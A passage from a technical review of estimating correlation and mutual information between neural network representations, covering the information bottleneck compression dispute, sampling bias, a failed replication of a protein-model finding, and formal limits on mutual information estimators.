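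The algorithm also shows why distinct values are a problem. If each value of X occurs only once, the average in step 2 covers a single input and copies g. Averaging then shrinks nothing, so the algorithm returns 1 from any starting function. For continuous variables, the researcher has to average over nearby values instead, and the size of the neighbourhood plays the same role as bin width.

Huang and Xu also derived how many samples are enough to learn good functions. Let |𝒳| and |𝒴| be the numbers of possible values, ε the acceptable loss in squared correlation compared with the best functions, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger loss. Their condition is

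$$n>\frac{4\alpha|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{24\alpha|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|}{\varepsilon}+\frac{4\alpha}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta$$

The constant α depends on the true distribution and tends to be larger when the best and second-best functions have nearly equal correlations. With ten values per variable, α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 40,000 samples. An earlier bound grew as 1/ε² and assumed known marginal distributions, so this one improves on it for small errors.

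The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer samples may well be enough. It also requires independent samples, finitely many values, and an ε below a level that depends on the unknown distribution. These assumptions rule out direct use on neural activations. If every input produces a different activation vector, |𝒳| is at least n, and the required sample size grows faster than n.

### Held-out evaluation

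The usual remedy is to learn the functions on some inputs and measure their correlation on others. The functions are fixed on the new inputs, so the score is an ordinary correlation between two lists of numbers. For unrelated layers, the score averages about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√m for m test inputs, or 0.06 for 250. This removes the upward bias caused by the search, both for CCA and for more flexible functions.

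This introduces a bias in the other direction, because functions learned from a finite sample usually correlate less strongly than the best possible pair. The acceptable loss in Huang and Xu's bound is this shortfall, expressed in squared correlation, and it cannot be negative.

For CCA, the random matrix model gives the size of the shortfall. With equal widths and c now the width divided by the number of training inputs, learned directions have an average correlation on new data of about

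$$\rho_{\text{held-out}}\approx\rho-\frac{c\,(1-\rho^2)}{(1-2c)\,\rho}$$

for correlations above the detection threshold. With 50 components per layer and 500 training inputs, a true correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.65 on the training inputs and 0.31 on new ones. A true correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.92 and 0.87.

The shortfall is larger if the researcher has only 500 inputs in total. Training on half of them raises c to 0.2 and the detection threshold to exactly 0.5. A true correlation of 0.5 would then give a held-out score close to zero. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 450 inputs at a time, would raise the score to about 0.29. A low held-out score on a few hundred inputs is therefore weak evidence that two layers have little in common.

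Kornblith and colleagues warned that scores from canonical ridge, a version of CCA that reduces the influence of low-variance directions, would still depend on sample size if researchers chose the amount of regularisation by cross-validation. The upward bias returns if the researcher also uses the test inputs to choose the number of components or the type of function, and only a third set of inputs removes it. Related inputs, such as tokens from one passage, must go into the same set.

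Reporting both scores is more informative than reporting one because, on average, the training score overestimates the best correlation within the chosen class of functions and the held-out score underestimates it. If the two are close, as in the example with a true correlation of 0.9, the sample is large enough for that class. Functions outside the class could still have a higher correlation, so even matching scores give only a lower bound on maximal correlation.

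Researchers use maximal correlation both in the theory of learned features and in training. Xu and Zheng (2024) prove in *Dependence Induced Representations* that the ideal features for a family of common training losses, including cross-entropy, are functions of the maximal correlation functions between inputs and labels. The result assumes that the variables take finitely many values and have a known distribution, so it doesn't address estimation from samples.

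De Plaen and colleagues train a network to make its features independent by minimising their maximal correlation. One small network transforms each feature, and another predicts the result from all the other features. The main network is trained to make these predictions fail. The transformed features are rescaled to variance 1, so an average squared error of 1 means the predictions are no better than guessing the mean. In theory, with unlimited networks and data, the features are then independent, but an error of 1 on new inputs shows only that these particular networks found no relationship.

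## Binned mutual information: whether networks compress their inputs

Researchers can also estimate MI by binning activations and applying the formula for discrete variables to the number of inputs in each bin. The best-known finding from this method is that networks spend most of their training discarding information about their inputs. Researchers have disputed this finding since 2017, and most of the dispute is about what the bins measure.

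The idea comes from the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. It describes the ideal summary T of an input X as one that keeps whatever helps to predict a label Y and drops the rest. Formally, T minimises

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y)$$

where β sets how much information about the label is worth. If training moves each layer towards this ideal, the layers should lose information about the input while keeping information about the label.

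### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer from 12 binary inputs, which have 4,096 possible patterns. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each hidden unit applied the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby split this range into 30 equal bins and treated the combination of bins across a layer's units as one discrete variable, T. They repeated the experiment 50 times with new starting weights and training samples.

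For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Then, over thousands of epochs, their MI with the input fell. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a small random batch of examples at a time. They believed compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. One of their own results complicates this view, because networks trained on only 5 percent of the patterns lost information about the label as they compressed.

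The mutual information calculation covered all 4,096 patterns, so it had no sampling error. If the compression is an artefact, the binning must have caused it.

### Saturating units

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Since ReLU has no upper limit, they used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations seen during training. MI with the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different estimator.

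Their explanation uses a network with a single hidden unit. The input X is Gaussian with variance 1, and the unit computes tanh(wX) for some weight w. The bin T is a function of the input, so knowing X leaves no uncertainty about T, and

$$I(X;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid X)=H(T)$$

where H is entropy. The binned MI therefore measures only how evenly the inputs spread over the bins. The table gives it for 30 bins.

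| Weight w | Binned MI (bits) | True MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | infinite |
| 1 | 4.88 | infinite |
| 10 | 2.04 | infinite |
| 100 | 1.15 | infinite |

With a small weight, the activations fall in the few bins around zero. As the weight grows, they spread out and then saturate, collecting near −1 and 1. The outermost bins begin where wX reaches ±1.68, and at a weight of 100 nearly every input falls in one of them. The binned T then has two about equally likely values, so the binned MI is about 1 bit. Training usually increases the weights, so the binned MI rises and then falls. But tanh is one-to-one, so the exact activation determines the exact input at every weight in the table.

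If all d units in a layer saturate, the layer occupies at most 2^d cells (combinations of bins), so its binned MI can't exceed d bits. For a saturated layer of five units, binned MI is at most 5 bits, even though the input has 12.

The rise in ReLU networks also depends on the bins. If the weight of a single ReLU unit doubles while the bins stay fixed, the positive half of the inputs spreads over twice as many bins. This adds about half a bit to the mutual information estimate, although the unit's output contains no more information about the input.

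Saxe and colleagues also tested whether batch noise causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalise. Networks that used the full training set for every update, and so had no batch noise, compressed by a comparable amount. Compression and generalisation each occurred without the other in some networks. In a task where some inputs were irrelevant, the hidden layers did lose information about those inputs, but while fitting the labels rather than in a later phase.

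### Replies with other estimators

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck* how the argument continued during peer review. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators, one based on kernel densities and the other on nearest neighbours, and still found no compression in ReLU layers. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues applied a new estimator to the disputed ReLU example and found both phases.

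Later studies did not settle the question. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) tabulates 20 entries from the literature, of which six report compression, five report none and nine report a mixture. Shwartz-Ziv, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also co-wrote one of the five, a later paper with Alexander Alemi on infinitely wide networks.

Lorenzen and colleagues also varied the number of bins. In tanh networks, both phases remained visible with 30, 100 and 256 bins, though the MI values rose. In ReLU networks with 30 bins, some later layers appeared to contain more information about the label than the earlier layers that fed them, which is impossible.

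### Infinite or constant information

A better estimator usually can't settle the dispute for an ordinary network, because there is no informative true value to estimate. Suppose X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a unit copies it exactly. With m equal bins, the MI is log m, which grows without limit as the bins get finer. Continuous inputs also give an infinite MI for tanh and many other common activation functions. In the journal version of their paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue that the reported phases largely reflect the assumptions researchers make to get a finite number.

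Treating the data set as the whole population makes the MI finite but constant. If n different inputs all land in different cells, each occupied cell has probability 1/n, and

$$I(X;T)=H(T)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1n\log\frac1n=\log n$$

In the running example, two of the 500 inputs would hardly ever share a cell, even with only two bins per unit. The estimate is therefore log 500, or 6.21 nats, for almost any layer, whether its weights are trained or random.

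The estimate of MI with the labels fails in the same way. When each cell holds one input, the cell determines that input's label, so the estimate equals the entropy of the labels. For ten equally common classes this is 2.30 nats, and shuffling the labels does not change it.

Between these extremes, a binned value depends on how far apart the activations are relative to the bin width. Geiger concludes that compression in these plots is often geometric, meaning that activations shrink or cluster, while the layer may lose no information. Kernel density estimates depend on the kernel width in the same way, which explains why changing the estimator could change the answer. Geometric compression may still be worth studying, but it depends on scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them would leave the outputs the same but could change the binned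 MI.

### Noisy and quantised networks

One way to get a finite MI that can vary is to add noise to the network itself, as Goldfeld and colleagues did in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The noise passes on to later layers, which makes it hard for the rest of the network to tell apart two inputs with nearly equal activations. If the activations of 500 inputs are far apart compared with the noise, the MI is log 500, or 6.21 nats. If training gathers them into ten equal clusters, each much tighter than the noise and far from the others, the MI falls to log 10, or 2.30 nats.

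According to Lorenzen and colleagues and to Geiger, compression occurred in noisy networks, though not in every case, and it came from this kind of clustering. The study disputed the link between compression and generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues also argued that binned entropy is a reasonable measure of clustering, but that it misses the clustering in convolutional networks because their layers have high dimension. Their results support the view that compression really occurs in networks with noise, but most networks have none.

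Lorenzen and colleagues avoided noise by limiting the network's precision. They rounded each activation to one of 256 values during training, before passing it to the next layer. If two inputs have the same rounded activations, the next layer receives identical values for both, so counting over all 4,096 input patterns gives the exact MI. They trained 50 tanh and 50 ReLU networks on the 2017 task.

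| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Compression | Compression |
| Last hidden layer | Compression | No compression |
| Earlier hidden layers | Nearly constant MI | Little or no compression |

The compression reported in 2017 was partly an artefact of binning. The last tanh layer did lose information, but compression was far less general than the original plots suggested. ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits also showed small compression phases when their final hidden layer had two units. Wider networks kept all the information throughout training and were more accurate, at over 95 percent compared with about 90 percent for the narrower ones. This counts against the idea that good performance requires compression.

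The amount of information lost still depends on the precision. Networks with 16 values per activation lost more and fitted the data less well, while networks at ordinary 32-bit precision lost almost none. But unlike bins added afterwards, the rounding is part of how these networks compute, so it affects what information they can use.

### The bias of the counts

The experiments above used every possible input or treated the data set as the population. When the inputs are a sample from something larger, counting adds a bias. Let X have K₁ bins and Y have K₂, and let p̂ᵢⱼ be the share of the n inputs in bin i of X and bin j of Y. The plug-in estimate is

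$$\hat I=\sum_{ij}\hat p_{ij}\log\frac{\hat p_{ij}}{\hat p_i\,\hat p_j}\;\approx\;\frac12\sum_{ij}\frac{(\hat p_{ij}-\hat p_i\hat p_j)^2}{\hat p_i\,\hat p_j}$$

The approximation holds when the variables are nearly independent and the cells are well filled. The sum on the right equals the sum of squared canonical correlations between the two sets of bins. For independent variables it averages (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1)/(n − 1), by the same count as for unrelated layers in the previous section. Half of this is the bias:

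$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(K_1-1)(K_2-1)}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

With ten bins each and 500 inputs, this is 81/1,000, or 0.08 nats.

The same formula holds for dependent variables if every cell has nonzero probability, and it follows from the bias in estimating entropy. Because −p log p curves downwards, random variation in the estimate p̂ lowers the average of −p̂ log p̂ by about (1 − p)/(2n). Summed over K bins, this makes the plug-in entropy too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) on average. Since MI is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), its bias is about [(K₁K₂ − 1) − (K₁ − 1) − (K₂ − 1)]/(2n), which simplifies to (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1)/(2n), as above.

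With 30 bins per variable, there are 900 cells for 500 inputs, or 0.56 inputs per cell on average, so the derivation no longer applies. The table compares the formula with the actual average estimate for two independent variables with equally likely bins.

| Bins per variable | Inputs per cell (n = 500) | Formula (nats) | Actual average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
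| 50 | 0.2 | 2.40 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 9.80 | 2.82 |

At 30 bins the formula still happens to be close, but at 100 bins it gives more than twice the largest possible MI, log 100 (4.6 nats).

For dependent variables, the formula can fail badly even at 30 bins. If Y is an exact copy of X, only 30 of the 900 cells can hold an input. The true MI is log 30, or 3.40 nats, and the plug-in estimate averages 3.37. The bias is therefore −0.03, but the formula gives +0.84.

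### Corrections and sample sizes

The Miller–Madow correction, from the 1950s, adds (K − 1)/(2n) to each entropy, where K is usually the number of bins that contain at least one input. It works almost perfectly for the exact copy. For independent variables with 30 bins each, about 384 of the 900 cells are occupied, so the correction subtracts 0.33 nats and leaves 0.55 of the 0.87 nats of bias. Counting all 900 cells would remove nearly all of this bias, but would also reduce the estimate for the exact copy from 3.37 to 2.53 nats. The right correction depends on how many of the empty cells are empty only by chance.

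Liam Paninski showed in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (2003) that the plug-in estimate and its usual corrections can stay wrong even with unlimited data if the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of samples. Standard confidence intervals also understate the error because they don't account for bias. Paninski's own estimator weights the counts to minimise a bound on the worst error over all distributions with a given number of categories.

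Using fewer categories or more inputs is the simpler remedy. Under the formula, keeping the bias below 0.01 nats takes about 4,050 inputs for ten bins per variable, 42,000 for 30 and 490,000 for 100. The required number of inputs grows with the square of the number of bins. It grows much faster with the number of units, because each extra unit multiplies the number of cells. Estimating the mutual information between ten classes and three units with ten bins each takes about 450,000 inputs.

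### Soft bins in language models

Two recent studies of language models avoid this growth by assigning each hidden state to a fixed, small set of categories. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, use 100 random points on a sphere. They scale each token's activation vector to length 1, measure its cosine similarity to every point, and turn the similarities into 100 weights that add up to 1. Averaging these weights over all tokens gives a distribution, and its entropy is H(Z). Averaging only over tokens with the same label x gives H(Z | x), and the MI is

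$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-\sum_x P(x)\,H(Z\mid x)$$

They average the result over layers and divide by log 100. The label is the current token, or a sequence of two to four tokens ending with it. For the output information, I(Y;Z), the label comes from the text that follows.

The method handles width well. Cosines between random vectors shrink as 1/√d in a layer of width d, and the researchers adjust the sharpness of the weights to compensate. The estimate also can't saturate at log n, because there are only 100 categories no matter how many texts the researchers use.

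They applied it to checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open language models, using 10,000 texts of up to 512 tokens. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about both the input and the output rose at first, then information about the input fell, as in the 2017 account. The model with 1 billion parameters didn't compress in the same way. Across 47 models, the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which they call optimality, had a rank correlation of 0.52 with benchmark performance when the labels were single tokens.

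Conklin and colleagues checked the effect of sample size by increasing the number of texts, and found that the estimates for one, two and three tokens began to converge by about 5,000 texts. This is good evidence that single-token estimates are stable. It is weaker evidence for longer sequences, because many of them are rare and new ones keep appearing as the sample grows, so the estimates can level off while still biased.

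Rare sequences can bias the optimality ratio toward 1. If every sequence occurred only once, each H(Z | x) would come from a single state, and the average would be the same whether the labels came from the text before or after that state. The ratio would then be exactly 1 for any model, including a random one. In the study, longer sequences give ratios closer to 1, which Conklin and colleagues attribute partly to pressure on the model to represent tokens in context. Some of that increase could be bias. They acknowledge that estimates for four tokens are noisy, and a few exceed their theoretical limit of 1. Shuffling the labels and recomputing both MI values would show how much of each comes from rare sequences.

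This bias is less likely to explain the rise and fall within one model, since the texts and the number of categories are the same at every checkpoint. Geiger's objection still applies, though. Lower MI with the input means the states of different tokens overlap more in direction, but the model may still be able to tell the tokens apart.

### Discrete codes and planning

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) learn the categories from data. They train a separate network, a vector-quantised autoencoder, to replace a block of hidden states with one code from a short list and reconstruct the block from that code. They then count how often pairs of codes occur together to get a plug-in estimate of MI.

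They used this to ask how far ahead a model plans. They summarised everything the model had computed over the prompt with one of 256 codes, and its final state at a later token with one of 64. In text from an artificial grammar, the MI between the two codes fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a task that required finding a path through a graph, it remained high for later steps. When a graph had two correct paths, the prompt code also carried more information about the correct path the model didn't take than about a false one, 6 to 8 times as much on short paths and 1.4 to 1.9 times as much on long paths.

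Sampling bias is a small concern here. With lists of 256 and 64 codes, the formula gives a bias of 16,065/(2n), or 0.008 nats for a million sequences, and the researchers generated corpora of 4 and 16 million. They report that the plug-in estimate, a corrected version and Paninski's estimator gave essentially identical values. Their appendix prints the bias with the wrong sign, so the correction as written would double it. Any remaining bias would add about the same amount to the MI for the correct path and the false one, which would pull their ratio towards 1, so it can't explain ratios above 1.

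The codes are a larger source of error. In a test with a known MI, they preserved the order of strong and weak relationships at every list length, which supports comparing MI estimates but not relying on their absolute values. On short paths, the prompt code replaced about 590,000 numbers, and the reconstruction missed roughly 56 percent of their squared size. MI between codes can't exceed MI between the states they summarise, so high values are more informative than low ones. The steep fall in the grammar task could mean that the model plans only a few tokens ahead, or that 256 codes are too few to record a longer plan.

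## Neural estimates of mutual information: a finding that did not replicate

Binning doesn't work for layers with thousands of units, so many researchers train a neural network to estimate mutual information instead. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, audited one such estimate from their own work. It had suggested that the later layers of ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, lose information about complex interactions between mutations. In a second run with the same code, data and random seeds, the effect shrank from −0.107 to −0.017, and its sign depended on a detail of the evaluation. Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT-FMIB*, had published both runs a month earlier and drew no conclusion about ESM-2 from them.

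The data were measurements of 149,361 variants of GB1, a small protein domain that binds antibodies. The variants differ at four positions. If two mutations act separately, their joint effect is the sum of their individual effects, and any departure from that sum is an interaction. Let f₀₀ be the fitness of the original protein (how well it functions), f₁₀ and f₀₁ that of the two single mutants, and f₁₁ that of the double mutant. The interaction is then

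$$\tfrac14\left(f_{00}-f_{10}-f_{01}+f_{11}\right)$$

Similar signed averages over the 16 combinations of four mutations give 15 coefficients: four for single positions, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four positions. The researchers applied the same formulas to ESM-2's activations, which gave each coefficient a matching vector of 2,560 numbers. They then trained a network, called a critic, to score true pairs of vector and coefficient above mismatched pairs, and calculated MI from the scores. The full experiment used 1,395 critics, one for each combination of 31 layers, 15 coefficients and 3 seeds. They trained each critic on 7,352 sets of 16 variants and calculated the final scores on 613 other sets.

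Retention is the MI at the final layer divided by the highest MI at any layer. The contrast is the average retention of third- and fourth-order coefficients minus that of first- and second-order ones. The estimates in the last two columns use the replication's critics but form the mismatched pairs differently.

| Order of interaction | First run | Replication | Reordered pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
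| 1 | 0.960 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.948 |
| Contrast | −0.107 | −0.017 | −0.011 | +0.015 |

About four fifths of the change between the two runs came from the fourth order, which has only one coefficient. In an earlier robustness check, the researchers removed every set with one common mutation, and the contrast grew to −0.184. This was falsely reassuring because they had also run that check only once, so it couldn't show variation between runs.

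Only 23 percent of the replicated critics reached their best validation score at the same training step as in the original run. Individual MI estimates differed by 0.081 nats on average and by as much as 0.688. For one critic, the researchers ran identical code on two machines with different graphics processors and got −0.064 and 0.623 nats. The first value matched the original run exactly and the second matched the replication. Small rounding differences may have grown during training, but the machines also differed in other ways. Nobody had recorded which processors the two full runs used.

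### Changing the estimator

Retention divides by the highest of 31 noisy estimates, so it has the same bias as any search over layers. In their audit, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore also compared the average MI of lower- and higher-order coefficients directly at the final layer, using the original estimator, MINE, and three alternatives. A positive difference means that the layer carries more measurable information about the lower orders.

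| Estimator | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.284 |
| InfoNCE | −0.116 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Bounded version of MINE | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.172 |
| SMILE | 0.225 | 0.235 | 0.172 |

They conclude that two of the three alternatives stabilise the result. But MINE also kept the same sign for every seed, and SMILE changed sign between seeds when they went back to the retention ratio. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the ratio, as they acknowledge. The new comparison also addresses a different question, because it shows which information is easier to measure at the final layer, not whether the model lost any before that layer.

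Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that gives the same answer every time, explained 98, 96, 91 and 82 percent of the variance in the coefficients of orders one to four. If the first-order coefficients were Gaussian, explaining 98 percent of their variance would imply at least 2.0 nats of MI, but MINE estimated only 1.0 nats for them at the final layer. Fitness effects need not be Gaussian, but the gap suggests that MINE's critic networks failed to capture much of the available information.

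The decline with order may partly reflect noise in the fitness data. All 15 coefficients average the same 16 measurements, so their errors are similar in size and matter more when the true coefficient is small. The sets also overlap heavily, because each position has only 19 alternative amino acids and each alternative appears in hundreds of the 8,210 sets. A good score on the test sets is therefore weak evidence of performance on new mutations.

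### A planted signal

To find out whether the critics could recover a known amount of information, the researchers hid a signal in synthetic data. They drew a Gaussian number E, multiplied it by a gain g, and added it along one direction u of a vector of independent noise η:

$$R=g\,E\,u+\eta,\qquad I(R;E)=\tfrac12\log(1+g^2)$$

The vectors had 4,096 or 5,120 coordinates, to match two other protein models, and the sample sizes were the same as for GB1. With a gain of 1.5, the true MI is 0.589 nats. The table gives the average share of this MI that each estimator recovered over three synthetic data sets.

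| Estimator | 4,096 coordinates | 5,120 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | 24% | 20% |
| Bounded version of MINE | 29% | 22% |
| SMILE | 26% | 20% |
| Critic with the true direction | 98.7% | 93.3% |

With a gain of 1, the three blind estimators recovered only 10 to 14 percent. Their results were stable across seeds and ranked strong signals above weak ones, so checking for stability or correct ranking would not have revealed the shortfall.

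The critic in the last row received only the projection of R onto u. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out that this changed two things at once, the critic's knowledge and the size of its input, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference. A simple calculation shows that the sample itself contained enough information. Suppose we weight each coordinate by its sample covariance with E. In 5,120 dimensions with 7,352 samples, the squared cosine between the resulting direction and u is about

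$$\frac{g^2}{g^2+d/n}=\frac{2.25}{2.25+0.70}=0.76$$

Projecting new data onto that direction preserves about 0.50 nats, or 85 percent of the true MI. This method works because it assumes a linear signal and equal noise in every direction. Training the critics required searching a much larger class of functions with the same data.

### Nearest neighbours

The main alternative that needs no training is the nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov and colleagues, known as KSG. It has three steps:

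1. For each input, find its k nearest neighbours, where the distance between two inputs is the larger of their distances in X and in Y.
2. Count the inputs that are at least as close in X as the farthest of those k neighbours. Call this number n_x, and find n_y in the same way.
3. Average over all N inputs:

$$\hat I=\psi(k)-\frac1k+\psi(N)-\big\langle\psi(n_x)+\psi(n_y)\big\rangle$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers, so the estimate is roughly the average of log(kN/(n_x n_y)). Suppose N is 500 and k is 3. If X and Y are unrelated, an input needs about 39 neighbours in each to have 3 in common, and 3 × 500/39² is about 1, so the estimate is near zero. If X and Y are closely related, the same few inputs are neighbours in both, and the estimate is high. Holmes and Nemenman explain in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with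 error bars* (2019) that the method keeps the neighbourhood size the same for X, Y and the pair so that the errors in the three entropies partly cancel.

*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that KSG converges to the true MI as the sample grows. At any finite sample size, however, the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k, because neither n_x nor n_y can be smaller than k. For 500 inputs and k = 3, this limit is 4.96 nats. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) uses this kind of argument to prove that the required sample size grows exponentially with the true MI.

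They trace the problem to the assumption that the data are spread evenly within each neighbourhood. When two variables are strongly dependent, their values lie along a thin ridge, so a box around a few neighbours is mostly empty. Fitting a rotated box to the ridge helps if the relationship is smooth, and it removes the ceiling.

High dimension causes a related problem. In the running example with uncorrelated units, all the inputs are nearly the same distance apart, so even an input's nearest neighbours are far away. The neighbourhood then covers a large part of the data, and the density varies widely within it. Abdelaleem and colleagues put the practical limit of traditional estimators at about ten dimensions for X and Y together.

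### True pairs and shuffled pairs

Neural estimators avoid distances. MI measures how different the true pairs (x, y) are from pairs in which x and y come from different inputs. A critic T(x, y) assigns a score to each pair, and the Donsker–Varadhan bound turns the scores into a lower bound on MI:

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\text{true}}\big[T(x,y)\big]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(x,y)}\big]$$

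The gap between the two sides measures how much the shuffled pairs, reweighted in proportion to e^T, still differ from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when T is the log of the ratio of the true density to the shuffled density, plus any constant. MINE trains a network to maximise the right-hand side, replacing the expectations with sample averages.

The choice of mismatched pairs explains the sign change in the protein study. For the original evaluation, the researchers sorted the test sets and paired each vector with the coefficient a fixed number of places further down the list. Nearby sets in such a list can share mutations, so some mismatched pairs probably resembled true ones. With this pairing, MINE's scores were on average about 70 percent of those it gave with the alternative pairings.

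InfoNCE takes a batch of B true pairs and compares each x with all the y values in the batch:

$$I_{\text{InfoNCE}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{T(x_i,y_j)}}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction is at most B and the estimate is at most log B. A critic that always identifies the right partner reaches this limit, which is 4.85 nats (7 bits) for a batch of 128 and 6.21 nats for a batch of all 500 inputs.

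The Donsker–Varadhan bound has no such ceiling, but its second term is hard to estimate because a few rare pairs dominate the average of e^T. For jointly Gaussian variables and the best possible critic, the relative standard deviation of this average over N shuffled pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{2I}-1}{N}}$$

Some neural estimators of mutual information (MI) train a network T, then take the mean of T over real pairs and subtract the log of the mean of e^T over shuffled pairs. The second mean depends heavily on rare pairs with large T, so it varies widely between samples when MI is high. For two correlated Gaussian variables, the optimal T and 500 shuffled pairs, its standard deviation relative to its true value is 0.11 when the true MI is 1 nat, 0.90 at 3 nats and 6.6 at 5 nats. If the sample misses the rare pairs, this mean is too small and the MI estimate is too high. The SMILE estimator limits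 T to a fixed range when computing this mean, which reduces the variance, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on MI.

Overfitting is the third problem. With 500 inputs and layers of 4,096 units, even a critic of the form xᵀWy can give every training pair a high score and every mismatched pair a score of zero, even if the two layers are unrelated. The InfoNCE estimate on the training data would then be 6.21 nats, the same value that binning gives for almost any layer. When Abdelaleem and colleagues trained critics on 256 samples, the training estimate rose past the true MI without slowing, while the estimate on new data rose at first and then collapsed.

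### A ceiling on guaranteed bounds

The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a moderate number of samples would guarantee an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in that proof and proved a limit that applies to every method. Let B be any rule that turns N independent samples of (X, Y) into a number. Suppose that, for every possible distribution of (X, Y), the true MI is at least B with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N ≥ 50, with probability at least 0.96,

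$$B\;\le\;2\ln N+5$$

The proof uses entropy, which is an upper bound on the MI between discrete variables. Continuous variables reduce to this case, because their MI is the highest value obtainable by binning them. The proof starts with a distribution that has a huge number of possible values. It constructs a second distribution by keeping the kN² most probable values as they are and spreading the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. The new distribution has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

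The two distributions are hard to tell apart from N samples. Each of the rarer values has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), so the chance that any of them appears twice is about 0.5/k. Without such a repeat, both distributions produce the same patterns of repeated and unrepeated values. A rule that is safe for the new distribution must therefore also give a low answer for the original one, with probability at least 1 − 0.01 − 1.01/k. Setting k = 34 makes this probability 0.96 and the limit 2 ln N + 4.2, slightly below the stated limit.

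In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) give a simpler limit of log n. Their theorem concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a distribution p differs from a distribution q. Suppose a rule uses n samples from each distribution and, for every p and q, gives a valid lower bound on the divergence with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the bound is at most log n.

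The proof replaces q with a mixture of p and q in which p has weight 1/n. The divergence from p to this mixture is at most log n. With probability at least 1/4, none of the n samples from the mixture comes from p, so they look exactly like samples from q. A safe rule must allow for this possibility.

The two limits differ greatly for 100 independent pairs of Gaussian variables, each with a correlation of 0.5. The MI is −50 log(0.75), or 14.4 nats.

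| Limit | Highest guaranteed bound at n = 500 | Samples needed to guarantee 14.4 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ln N + 5 | 17.4 nats | at least 110 |
| log n | 6.2 nats | at least 1.77 million |

Ozair and colleagues extend their limit to MI because MI is the KL divergence between the true pairs and the shuffled ones. That step doesn't seem fully justified, because the proof mixes shuffled pairs with true ones. The mixture is no longer a set of shuffled pairs, so its divergence from the true pairs is not an MI. The log n limit therefore applies to methods that treat the two kinds of pairs as samples from arbitrary distributions, but not necessarily to every method for MI. McAllester and Stratos call this setting awkward and present the entropy proof as more natural. For 500 inputs, their theorem does not rule out a guaranteed bound of 14.4 nats, but it doesn't show that any method can provide one.

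### What assumptions can buy

Both theorems limit only guaranteed lower bounds that hold for every distribution, not estimates that assume some structure. In the Gaussian example, a researcher who knows which variables form pairs can estimate each correlation from 500 inputs and add up the MI of the pairs. The total has a standard deviation of about 0.22 nats and a bias of about 0.1 nats.

If all 200 variables are jointly Gaussian, the researcher can estimate the mutual information even without knowing the pairs. The plug-in estimate from the sample covariance matrix averages about 27 nats, nearly twice the true value. But for Gaussian data its bias depends only on the sample size and the two widths, so the researcher can calculate it exactly, here 12.7 nats, and subtract it. If the data aren't Gaussian, the same correction can give a badly wrong answer.

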